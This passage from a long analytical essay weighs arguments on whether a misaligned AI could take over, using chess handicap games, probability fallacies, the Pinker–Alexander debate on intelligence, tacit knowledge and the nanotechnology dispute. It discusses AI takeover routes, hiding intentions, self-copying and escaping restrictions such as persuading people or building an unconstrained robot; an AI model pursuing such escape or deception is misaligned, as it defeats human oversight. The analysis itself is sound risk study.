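Chess players also start with equal armies, so a small difference in skill can be decisive, whereas an AI that turned against humanity would begin with no territory, factories or soldiers of its own. Understanding AI adds that physicists such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb without gaining much political power, because the government controlled the resources they needed. That example is weaker than it looks, since neither man was trying to take over the United States.

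Chess is a better test, because a strong player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting with pieces missing. titotal, an amateur with a one-in-a-million chance of beating Stockfish in an even game, won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen. He avoided disasters and exchanged pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns, he began with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30 per cent. If both sides then lost all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 against 18, a lead of 50 per cent, and Stockfish would have little left to set traps with.

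Smaller handicaps helped titotal much less. With two bishops missing, Stockfish lost about half the games. With one rook missing, it won about 20 in a row before titotal drew, and titotal needed about 30 more games to win one. With only a knight missing, titotal lost every time. From these games, titotal concludes that some disadvantage in resources will always be too great to overcome, however intelligent the weaker side is. Stockfish did not win without its queen, although Miles's reasoning implied that it must.

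But Stockfish is not a specialist in playing with missing pieces, and some newer bots are. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, the developers of the Leela odds bots train them against networks that imitate human players, so the bots learn to exploit the mistakes people make. The post's author loses almost every game to the bot that plays without a queen, and compares playing these bots to playing chess while tired. (The author also suspects that the published results flatter the bots.)

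Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a harder test. One bot gave up its queen for one of its opponent's knights, a net loss of about six pawns. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who ran the challenge, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore it over 30 consecutive games. Players had three minutes each per game. After 300 games the bot had scored over 86 per cent, mostly against international masters, the rank below grandmaster. Kaufman then allowed players an extra second per move, but several days still passed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the best fast players in the world, won the prize, 20 to 14.

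Leela did much better than an earlier estimate implied. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* valued a pawn at about 200 rating points, and concluded that a grandmaster should easily beat AlphaZero, rated about 3,500, if AlphaZero started without its queen. At the same value per pawn, swapping a queen for a knight should reduce a 3,500 engine to about 2,300. Leela performed at about 2,600, even in the slower games. Kaufman is sure that the bot would do noticeably worse with each extra minute of thinking time, so the estimate may be more accurate for long games.

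Some handicaps are still too great for a strong engine to overcome. A reader of the LeelaPieceOdds post, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games in their life, beat the bot after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The outcome depends on the size of the handicap, the engine's skill, its practice with the handicap and the time available. Kaufman also observed that a handicap helps a weak player less, because they will probably blunder the extra piece away. Humanity's armies and power stations would likewise help most if people noticed the threat and knew what to do about it. One of titotal's readers objected that an AI would not reveal itself until it had already won, and titotal's optimism does depend on someone discovering the AI early.

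Given the chess reply, a forecaster doesn't have to list the AI's moves, but still has to explain how an AI that begins with almost nothing could get enough to win. To their credit, *AI 2027* and Karnofsky both try to explain this.

### Detail makes a story less probable

Critics who ask for more detail should be careful what they ask for. The probability that two things both happen can never be higher than the probability that one of them does:

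P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People often judge a detailed claim to be more likely than a broader claim that includes it. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a study in which they described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent of the students in one group chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

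Some people may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, but that doesn't explain another of their experiments, in which each professional forecaster saw only one version of a question. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher figures. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by giving a reason for it, but it was also another event that had to happen.

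A takeover story works the same way. The 6–4 vote, the leaked memo and the peace treaty make *AI 2027* more gripping but less likely than the bare claim that an AI will take over somehow. Readers should therefore be suspicious of how convinced they feel at the end, but some criticism is also unfair. Showing that the treaty is absurd lowers the probability of takeover by at most the small probability we had given to takeovers involving that treaty.

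Critics can fairly ask for evidence. Suppose I say that my cousin will get to the other side of a river by noon. If I add that she will cross in a red canoe, my prediction is less likely to come true. If I instead point out that there is a bridge, I give you a reason to believe the prediction without changing it. The figures on time horizons in *AI 2027* are like the bridge, because they support the claim that AI will speed up research. The vote is more like the canoe. A forecaster can answer the missing-path objection by giving more evidence, without adding any details about how the catastrophe would happen.

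Identifying specific paths to catastrophe can also help people block them, even if each one is improbable. Hanania suggested to the reader who brought up Carlsen that we could still think about the easiest or most likely paths and try to close them off, which might at least delay a catastrophe. Several of his readers thought engineered viruses were the most promising route, and he took this as another argument for shutting down research into them.

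### The sceptic's version of the mistake

A sceptic can make a forecast look very improbable by dividing it into many steps and giving each a moderate probability. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's main complaint that people multiply the absolute probability of each step when they should use its probability given that all the earlier steps have happened.

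Yudkowsky's example is Nate Silver, the election forecaster. In 2015 Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50 per cent chance of surviving each one, which comes to 1 in 64, or about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky suspected that when Silver thought about the later stages, he imagined the candidate of 2015, whom he didn't take seriously, rather than a candidate who had already survived the earlier ones. (Trump's victory alone doesn't prove that Silver was wrong, because things with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen.)

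Two people who disagree modestly about each of the four steps in the case for catastrophe can reach very different probabilities for all four together. The steps came to about 41 per cent when each had an 80 per cent chance, conditional on the ones before it. If each has a 50 per cent chance instead, they come to 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent. These numbers, like all the others below, are only illustrations.

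Using absolute probabilities can also make a large difference. Imagine that there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, powerful AI is easy to build and hard to control, and each of the four steps has a 90 per cent chance. In the other, each step has a 10 per cent chance. Someone who doesn't know which world this is should give each step, considered separately, a probability of 50 per cent. Multiplying those four figures gives 6 per cent again, but the correct answer is much higher:

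½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33 per cent

The first steps happening would be evidence that the rest will too. If somebody has built a superintelligence, we are probably in a world where the other steps are also likely.

Two more errors make the final probability too low. A sceptic may treat a step as necessary when there is a way around it, and an honest person who slightly underestimates the probability of each of ten steps will greatly underestimate their product. Multiplying the probabilities is still a valid method. A critic who thinks carefully about a world with a misaligned superintelligence, and still gives the superintelligence only a small chance of defeating humanity, should get a small product. Yudkowsky's warning is a reason to check how someone arrived at the figures, but a low result alone isn't evidence of a mistake.

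### Many routes that share one premise

Forecasters often reply that an AI needs only one way to win. Hanania makes the same point in answering his readers: "Only one way of killing or threatening to kill humanity has to work". One reader had suggested an engineered disease, and Hanania added nuclear weapons, attacks on infrastructure and blackmail. If the routes are independent, even unlikely ones soon add up. With five routes that each have a 3 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

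1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14 per cent

Small errors add up too, so someone who slightly overestimates the chance of every route on a long list can get an alarming total. If the true chance of each route is 1 per cent, the total is only about 5 per cent.

Independence is a bigger problem. Suppose that all five routes need the same capability, such as being able to plan in secret for months, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that any AI will ever have it. If an AI has the capability, each route works 15 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Considered separately, each route still has a 3 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.15), but the total is now lower:

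0.2 × (1 − 0.85⁵) ≈ 11 per cent

With only five routes, the difference is small. It becomes large if the forecaster keeps adding to the list:

| Number of routes | All independent | All need the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 11% |
| 10 | 26% | 16% |
| 20 | 46% | 19% |
| 50 | 78% | just under 20% |

The figures in the last column can't exceed 20 per cent, because in the other 80 per cent of cases none of the routes would work. If the capability had only a 2 per cent chance of existing, the total couldn't exceed 2 per cent, even with a thousand routes. A long list of ways for an AI to kill people therefore doesn't answer someone who doubts that an AI will be capable enough to use any of them. The forecaster needs evidence that the capability will exist, or routes that don't require it.

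Karnofsky's scenario is useful because it involves human-level AIs, so a critic who rejects superintelligence still has to address it. But the AIs have to unite against us without being caught, and a list of the weapons they might use afterwards will not persuade anyone who doubts they could do so.

### Can any evidence count against the forecast?

Critics sometimes say that catastrophe forecasts are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show them to be wrong. They argue that a forecaster can always say that a well-behaved AI may be biding its time, or that an AI whose attack failed wasn't powerful enough. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations, which a forecast compatible with every outcome would not do.

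Some of the forecasts could be proved wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues give dates for each stage of their story, and readers can check them. Yudkowsky and Soares's title would be false if someone built a superintelligence and we all survived. But no number of peaceful years would refute a forecast of disaster "eventually". The opposite claim, that AI will never wipe us out, can't be refuted either, because nobody would be left to record the refutation. The charge of unfalsifiability therefore applies to vague claims on either side, and it doesn't show that a forecast is false.

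Swoboda and colleagues show that one sceptical argument has a problem similar to unfalsifiability, though they don't discuss unfalsifiability itself. The argument is that AI can threaten our existence only through human failings such as carelessness, malice or bad regulation. Since we already have good reasons to correct those failings, we needn't spend much on studying takeovers by a superintelligence. They reply that separate groups of researchers might each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous when someone combines their results. A defender could say that failing to coordinate is a human failing too. But if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, the argument becomes trivially true and no longer helps us decide what to do.

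Their reply to sceptics who say we could just switch the machine off has a similar weakness. It relies on Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, under which an AI that failed to escape would not have been a superintelligence, so no failed escape could count against their argument.

They conclude that three popular arguments, including the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, give no compelling reason to discount existential risk or make it a lower priority. They don't estimate how large the risk is, and refuting three arguments against a forecast doesn't show that the forecast is correct.

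Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask whether science could settle the hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity". This is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. A direct experiment would be too dangerous unless we were already confident that the hypothesis is false, and even indirect tests usually require someone to build powerful AI. The alternative is a theoretical model, so they work out what such a model would have to contain.

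They explain their method with a rocket. If Bob says that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives, they can't test his argument with a model in which the Moon stands still. A model that tests the argument for extinction must likewise include everything the argument relies on:

- Human concerns such as happiness and harm must be complicated things that are hard to specify. A game in which the AI has one button for "help" and another for "harm" won't do.
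- The AI must be able to take apart or alter almost anything in its surroundings.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have at least one way around the restrictions people place on it.

They illustrate the last condition with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot that has no such orders, rub out the chalk, or find a trick nobody had foreseen.

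For a rigorous proof, experts would also have to work out the AI's best strategy in the model. The real world meets every condition except this one. Simple problems in game theory can meet it, but they fail most of the others. Each condition makes a model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model that met them all would be too complicated to solve. They conclude that extinction by AI, whether or not the danger is real, might be invisible to existing scientific methods.

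Poor prospects for a proof are no reason to conclude that the danger is unreal or to assume that it is real. Kovarik and colleagues also allow that researchers might split the question into smaller ones and study those separately. For example, people can test whether an AI hides its intentions or copies itself to another computer before any catastrophe happens. But the paper doesn't address the missing-path objection, because it assumes an AI that can pursue its goal with unlimited power and leaves open whether such an AI is realistic.

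## Is intelligence one power that can keep rising?

Pinker thinks forecasters find a superintelligence easy to imagine because they misunderstand intelligence. In a passage of his open letter that Alexander quotes, he accuses them of treating it as "a quantity of power". They start with animals, move up through dull people and smart people to AI, and extend the line until they reach an omniscient superintelligence. Pinker answers that any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at solving some problems and not others. (He adds that its knowledge is limited by what observation and experiment can provide, which is the subject of the next section.)

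A pocket calculator illustrates his point. It multiplies better than any person, but if it were a million times faster, it would still only do arithmetic.

Pinker held this view long before he quarrelled with Alexander. He argued about it with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2022, and a blog post on their exchange that year, *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence*, connects it with his research on the mechanisms behind regular and irregular verbs. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania suggests that the opposing view may come from debates about g, psychologists' name for the common element behind their finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He considers many objections to g ridiculous, and wonders whether arguing about them has primed people to see intelligence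 as a single scale that covers every species and machines too.

### Order, steps and multiples

People in the AI industry sometimes talk as Pinker describes. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". It also quotes the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, then extrapolated the trend to artificial general intelligence by 2027. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

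These statements require different kinds of scale. Saying that one model is more intelligent than another only requires ranking them. Altman's formula implies that every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so it also requires a scale with equal steps. Wang's multiple requires a true zero as well, meaning a zero that stands for no intelligence. A 20°C day isn't twice as hot as a 10°C day, because 0°C is just the temperature at which water freezes. IQ has no true zero either, so someone who scores 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. Psychologists set the average at 100 and choose the spread so that about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

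*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* argues that nobody has ever justified the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities. It cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence, as something measurable, had to start out as "what the tests test". This is a fair objection to Altman's formula, and Wang's multiple has no clear meaning, but someone can forecast catastrophe without relying on either.

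### Alexander's evidence

In his reply, Alexander relies only on ranking models by intelligence. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass humans. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason for it to do so now or just before AI reaches human level.

He also argues that general ability isn't unique to humans. By his account, psychologists have found something like g in rats; Reader, Hager and Laland found it in primates; and MacLean and colleagues found something similar in birds. More recent work compares animals of all kinds, and he thinks the general factor may depend on little more than the number of neurons.

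Alexander sees the same pattern in AI. The models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in those skills. He cites a paper by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto which found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variance in models' scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of skills from grammar to software engineering. He suspects that one law might eventually relate animals' neuron counts to the sizes of AI models, after adjusting for training, but he doesn't ask Pinker to accept this.

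### What a common factor shows

Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. If one factor accounts for 80 per cent of it, we can predict a model's scores fairly well from its position on that factor. Our typical error would be about 45 per cent (√0.2) of what it would be if we guessed the average every time. Alexander applies the 80 per cent to "any benchmark", but a figure like this is normally a share of the total variance across all the tests, so some benchmarks could follow the factor much more closely than others.

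This is good evidence that language models, unlike calculators, have broad abilities. A new model that is better at one thing is usually better at many others. But this doesn't show that a single underlying power is behind all these gains. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that a general factor can appear in test scores even if no general ability exists, as long as each test draws on many small abilities.

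Suppose there are 100 small abilities, all unrelated to one another, and each of ten tests draws on 78 of them at random. Any two tests will have about 61 abilities in common, so their scores will correlate at about 61 ÷ 78, or 0.78. If all the tests correlate with one another to that degree, the share of the variance that a single factor accounts for is:

(1 + 9 × 0.78) ÷ 10 ≈ 80 per cent

This is the figure Alexander cites, but it comes from a hypothetical world with only separate mechanisms. So the scores could rise together, as Alexander says, even if Pinker is right that the mechanisms are separate.

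It also matters which models we compare. If you tested children between the ages of five and fifteen, height, vocabulary and running speed would be strongly correlated, because all three increase with age. That wouldn't show that taller adults know more words. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-6 is similar, since the later model is larger and had more training data. Alexander accepts that scale is the common cause. His argument works as long as companies keep building bigger models and bigger models keep getting better at many things, even if intelligence isn't a single thing.

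The correlations are much weaker evidence about skills that nobody has tested. Statisticians find a common factor by analyzing differences between scores. If every model scores zero on a task, there are no differences to analyze, so we can't use the result to predict whether the next model will succeed. This problem applies both to designing nanotechnology and to secretly winning over two governments. Alexander does say that the models with the best scores are also better at "fuzzy" skills such as situational awareness, agency and working on long tasks. These are closer to what an AI would need for a takeover, but they would still have to carry over from the tasks used to measure them to a long conflict with suspicious opponents.

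The animal studies have similar limits. A general factor across species supports the ordinary view that chimpanzees are smarter than mice, but it allows for large exceptions. Clark's nutcracker, a bird with a tiny brain compared with ours, hides tens of thousands of seeds each autumn and finds most of them months later, which few people could do.

### What an index shows

Alexander's other evidence is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which he describes as a sort of IQ for AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into one number for each model. The method resembles the Elo system in chess, with benchmarks in place of opponents. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch estimates both from the results, so it can compare old and new models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's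 *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) list scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026).

The newer model scores about 41 points higher, which confirms that it does better on tests, including much harder ones. But we know what a model scoring 167 can do only because people have used one. Nobody can look up what a model scoring 200 could do, let alone how it would fare in a conflict with people.

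OpenAI has proposed another single number. According to Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e intelligenza umana, oltre la logica del quoziente intellettivo* (2026), Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman suggested in November tracking progress by "perplexity", which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI calls this the closest thing to a model's IQ. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and current models score below 0.8, where lower is better. (In its textbook form perplexity can't go below 1, so these figures must be on some other scale, perhaps a logarithmic one.)

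A drop from 0.91 to 0.8 is only about 12 per cent. Yet GPT-4 could do simple sums about trophies on a table, which GPT-3 could not, while Alexander credits an unreleased OpenAI model of 2026 with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. A small change on this scale can therefore go with a huge change in what a model can do. This should worry anyone who hopes that progress will be gradual, but it also means that forecasters can't predict future abilities from the curve.

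### Supersized machines

Alexander argues that words like "big" and "smart" are ambiguous in close cases but perfectly clear in extreme ones. A cruise ship is bigger than a person, even though size can be measured in several ways. He draws on *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues that pretends to prove no machine could ever be larger than a human, on the grounds that size isn't one thing. In Alexander's retelling, some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat, a snake may be many feet long but only inches high, and a bubble has a large surface but contains very little solid matter, so it would be naive to call any machine "bigger" than a person.

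The parody refutes the claim that "more intelligent than a human" can't mean anything. A cruise ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so it is bigger however we weight those measurements. Likewise, an AI that did everything better than people would be more intelligent on any reasonable definition, even if we hadn't agreed on a scale.

But the comparison assumes that AI will end up ahead in every respect. Alexander thinks GPT-6 plainly beats GPT-2 at everything, which is hard to dispute over such a long interval. Progress can be less even over shorter ones. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi judged that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had gained intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness". Today's models, like the snake, are ahead of people in some respects and behind in others.

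Pinker held to his position in his reply of 23 November 2026, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir". Robbins's Rand asks "Smarter at what?" in response to Alexander's fear of machines much smarter than humans.

That question is better than asking whether intelligence is a quantity, and better than Rand's next objection, that the machine perceives nothing and so can't form concepts. The philosopher Tim Crane, interviewed by Arnold (2026) in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, likewise argues that AI systems are just computers, and doubts that their architecture could support a single point of view. Crane may be right, but a system can outperform people without having a point of view, as chess engines do.

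### Most tasks, all tasks, or enough to win

Robbins's question has at least three possible answers, and the dispute between Pinker and Alexander runs them together:

1. AI will exceed people at most tasks.
2. AI will exceed people at all tasks.
3. AI will exceed people by enough to defeat humanity.

Alexander's evidence mainly supports the claim about most tasks. The benchmarks cover a wide range of computer work, their scores have risen together for years, and the latest results in mathematics are far beyond what most people could do. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture whose proof Sable keeps to itself in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Common Dreams called the claim unverified at the time. In *AI #196*, thezvi later treated the hypothesis as proved and reported that Anthropic had used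 Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs.

The same issue of thezvi's newsletter describes AIs as "remarkably bad" at writing. AI may have settled one of the hardest problems in mathematics but still writes badly, and Pinker's account of mechanisms would lead us to expect roughly this unevenness. Alexander accepts that AI is now "spiky", better than people at some things and worse at others, but replies that if it keeps improving, it will eventually overtake us even at the things it does relatively badly.

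This follows only if AI keeps improving at those particular things. An AI that is half as good as a person at some skill and gets 10 per cent better each year will catch up in a little over seven years. If it levels off at 80 per cent of human ability, it will never catch up, however well it does elsewhere. Alexander is right that nobody has a compelling reason to put the ceiling just below human level, but the claim about all tasks requires every ceiling to be above human level. If there were 50 skills, each with an independent 98 per cent chance of passing human level, the chance that all of them would pass is only about 36 per cent (0.98⁵⁰). The common factor helps Alexander's case, because skills that rise together aren't independent, so the true figure would be higher.

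The forecasts don't require AI to exceed people at everything. Stockfish misjudges some fortresses in chess but still beats the best human players. An AI could similarly have weaknesses that never make it lose to people, and one that wrote mediocre novels could still be dangerous. Karnofsky's scenario requires only human-level ability at remote work.

Benchmark scores and general factors are weak evidence about whether AI could defeat humanity. That depends on what the AI starts with, how its opponents respond and how much extra ability helps, as the chess games played at odds showed. People are far more intelligent than rats and have been trying to get rid of them for centuries, but most cities still have rats. Rats have no control over the future, however, so if humanity survived on similar terms, it would still be a catastrophe by the definition used here. Alexander doesn't treat the matter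 as settled either. He has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker, though some of his doubt may be about whether the AI would be misaligned rather than whether it could win.

### "Intelligence is not magic"

Critics often put their doubts about winning in the form of a slogan, that intelligence is not magic. One commenter on Alexander's blog used it to argue that a superintelligence couldn't do anything very strange. A post from 2025, *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, replies that even human beings can do things that most of us would have thought impossible:

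- Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs come from, identified Indonesia from a picture of blue sky and Jordan from a patch of pavement.
- Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison.
- Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a sheet nineteen feet long after 20 minutes in a helicopter, with the right number of windows.
- Magnus Carlsen has played ten people at once while blindfolded.
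- Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering over the phone.

Readers of the post challenged most of these examples. One said that the Rainbolt video shows only his best guesses, and that he credits his skill mainly to practice. Guzmán's brother ran the cartel while he was in prison, and associates brought suitcases of cash to bribe the staff. Another reader said that playing chess blindfolded takes the same skill as reading many moves ahead, which any good player has to do. Wiltshire's feat needs little more than ordinary drawing skill and a perfect memory, which computers have had for decades. Another reader pointed out that surrender is often rational once the police have surrounded a building, so Voss may have persuaded the robbers to do what was already in their interest.

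Guzmán and Voss matter most, because the post's author uses them to argue that people couldn't keep a superintelligence locked up or resist its persuasion. The author grants that an AI in a sealed system would have no money for bribes, but doesn't think this would make much difference. A reader suggested a better example, Sergey Nechayev, a Russian revolutionary with no fortune who won over his prison guards with propaganda and used them to contact a terrorist group outside. But Nechayev could talk to his guards every day, and his friends still never got him out, because they were busy planning to assassinate the Tsar.

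The examples also partly support Pinker, because each of these people is extraordinary at one thing, usually after years of practice. There is no sign that Rainbolt could negotiate with bank robbers or that Voss could identify a country from its pavement. Several readers objected that the post treats narrow expertise as evidence of what general intelligence could do.

The best reply was that an AI might have all of these skills at once, and could use them in many places at the same time. This doesn't require a single power called intelligence, because a machine could be a collection of separate mechanisms, each as good as the best human specialist. Language models already have above-average knowledge of many fields. It would still matter a lot whether training in one skill improves others. If it does, a company that trains its AI on mathematics and code may also be making it better at deceiving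 people, without intending to or noticing. If it mostly doesn't, the AI will need practice at deception itself, and its makers will have more opportunities to see it fail.

Another reader pointed out that states and companies already combine the abilities of thousands of people and hire for any they lack, yet none of these powerful organisations has taken over the world. The reply was that an organisation can't copy its best employee a thousand times, make her work faster than a human can, or get more than sixteen hours' work out of her in a day. Computing power would give an AI these advantages even if it were no more intelligent than the employee.

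## Can an AI do without experiments and practical knowledge?

Some critics argue that an AI can't learn how the world behaves just by thinking. They say it also has to observe, try things and fail, which takes time however clever it is. For example, a thousand copies of a brilliant chemist could think about a reaction a thousand times as much as she does, but they would have to wait just as long to see whether it worked. These critics consider this the main weakness of catastrophe forecasts.

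### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly named the opposite belief "thinkism" in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog, The Technium. He was answering a scenario from the Singularity Institute, which later became Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The scenario was an early version of Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin*, but it included a timetable. The AI would learn to design the proteins within hours and have its first nanotechnology about two days after ordering them.

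The institute had also said that even humans could probably solve the remaining difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think. Kelly replied that they would still lack the facts. Nobody could discover how cells age by reading everything ever written on the subject, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. An AI might simulate a cell at many times its natural speed, but someone would have to check the simulation against real cells, which grow at their own pace. Kelly imagined an AI smarter than any human appearing on 12 February 2045 and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day.

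Pinker similarly argues, in the passage of his open letter that Alexander quotes, that any intelligent system has to get its knowledge of the world from observation and experiment. He had written in *Enlightenment Now* that people gain knowledge by testing explanations against reality, and that running an algorithm faster is no substitute. Alexander's reply mostly defends the idea that some AIs are smarter than others. That doesn't answer Pinker's point, because a very intelligent AI could still lack facts.

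Few forecasters would deny that an AI needs some contact with the world, and Kelly expects AI to speed up science. They disagree about how many new experiments an AI would need and how long those would take. Yudkowsky's point that twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose each answer takes a one-week experiment. If the AI can write down all twenty questions in advance, it can run the experiments side by side and finish in a week. If each question depends on the previous answer, it will need twenty weeks, however fast it thinks.

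Kelly's examples, which are mostly about curing diseases and extending life, also make science look slower than it would need to be for a catastrophe. Testing a life-extending drug takes decades because the drug has to work that long without harming the patient, but an AI that wanted people dead wouldn't need to check for side effects.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Scientists publish the data from their experiments, but they also learn things in the laboratory that they never write down. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this tacit knowledge. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". We can recognise a friend among thousands of strangers without being able to say how. Cyclists keep their balance by steering in the direction they are falling, but few of them could state this rule, and a beginner who memorised it would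 still fall off.

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi described a machine he had seen in Hungary for blowing light bulbs. An identical machine was working well in Germany, but for a year the Hungarian factory couldn't produce a single flawless bulb. The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in the early 1970s, when he studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None managed it from published articles alone, and the groups that succeeded had all been in touch with people who had already built one.

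An AI that learns mainly from books will lack the practical knowledge that books leave out. It can sometimes learn a skill that nobody has put into words, but only if someone has recorded the skill in a form a machine can learn from. Polanyi's own example was recognising faces, which computers have now learned to do from large numbers of labelled photographs, without anyone writing down the rules. For a great deal of laboratory work, nobody has made such recordings, and an AI that needed them would have to get someone to make them.

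The most direct evidence comes from a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience biology tasks to do in a real laboratory. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the language models of mid-2025. The main outcome was whether people finished the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2 per cent of the group with AI did (4 of 77), compared with 6.6 per cent of the others (5 of 76).

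The AI group did slightly better on individual tasks, with a higher success rate on four of the five. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made people about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

Critics are right that these models did very well on written biology tests but didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. But the trial was too small to show that AI makes little difference. Even if AI had doubled the chance of finishing, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more often than not. Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, and no comparable trial of a 2026 model seems to have appeared. The trial also didn't test what an AI could do with experienced staff, who would bring their own tacit knowledge.

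### A worked example: molecular nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example would require an AI to achieve more by thought alone than any of the other scenarios. The idea goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler, who described "assemblers" in *Engines of Creation* (1986). These were machines the size of large molecules that would build things by holding reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he calculated how well such machines might work, mainly ones made of diamond and similar materials, called diamondoid. He based his case on physics and chemistry rather than on a working assembler.

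Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He gave two reasons:

- **Fat fingers.** To control a reaction, an assembler would have to hold many atoms at once in a tiny space. Its fingers would themselves consist of atoms, so there wouldn't be room for them all.
- **Sticky fingers.** The atoms in the fingers would form bonds with the atoms they were holding, and the assembler wouldn't be able to let go.

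Drexler and several colleagues replied that he had never proposed such fingers. They pointed to the ribosome, the part of a living cell that makes proteins. It joins small molecules in a set order without fingers, so at least one sort of assembler already exists.

The two men continued the argument in letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003. Smalley accepted that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but said it would have to work in water, where it couldn't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his assemblers would work by mechanical positioning, without water. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together seldom produces the reaction you want, because the surrounding atoms have to move in the right way too.

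Neither convinced the other, although both were experts. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast such systems would work, how many errors they would make or how efficient they would be, and it recommended experiments. This is what we would expect if Kelly were right, but it shows only that human experts couldn't settle the matter by thinking.

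A superintelligence might do better, but the calculations would still be difficult. An exact quantum description of *n* particles that can each be in two states can require 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations and compare them with experiments to find out which ones to trust.

Researchers have built several relevant things since the debate:

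- In 2003, a team in Japan used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put them back, by mechanical force alone.
- In 2006, Paul Rothemund folded strands of DNA into flat shapes of his choosing, including smiley faces.
- In 2013, David Leigh's group in Manchester made a small molecular machine that joined three amino acids in a fixed order. It took hours over each one, whereas a ribosome can add several in a second.
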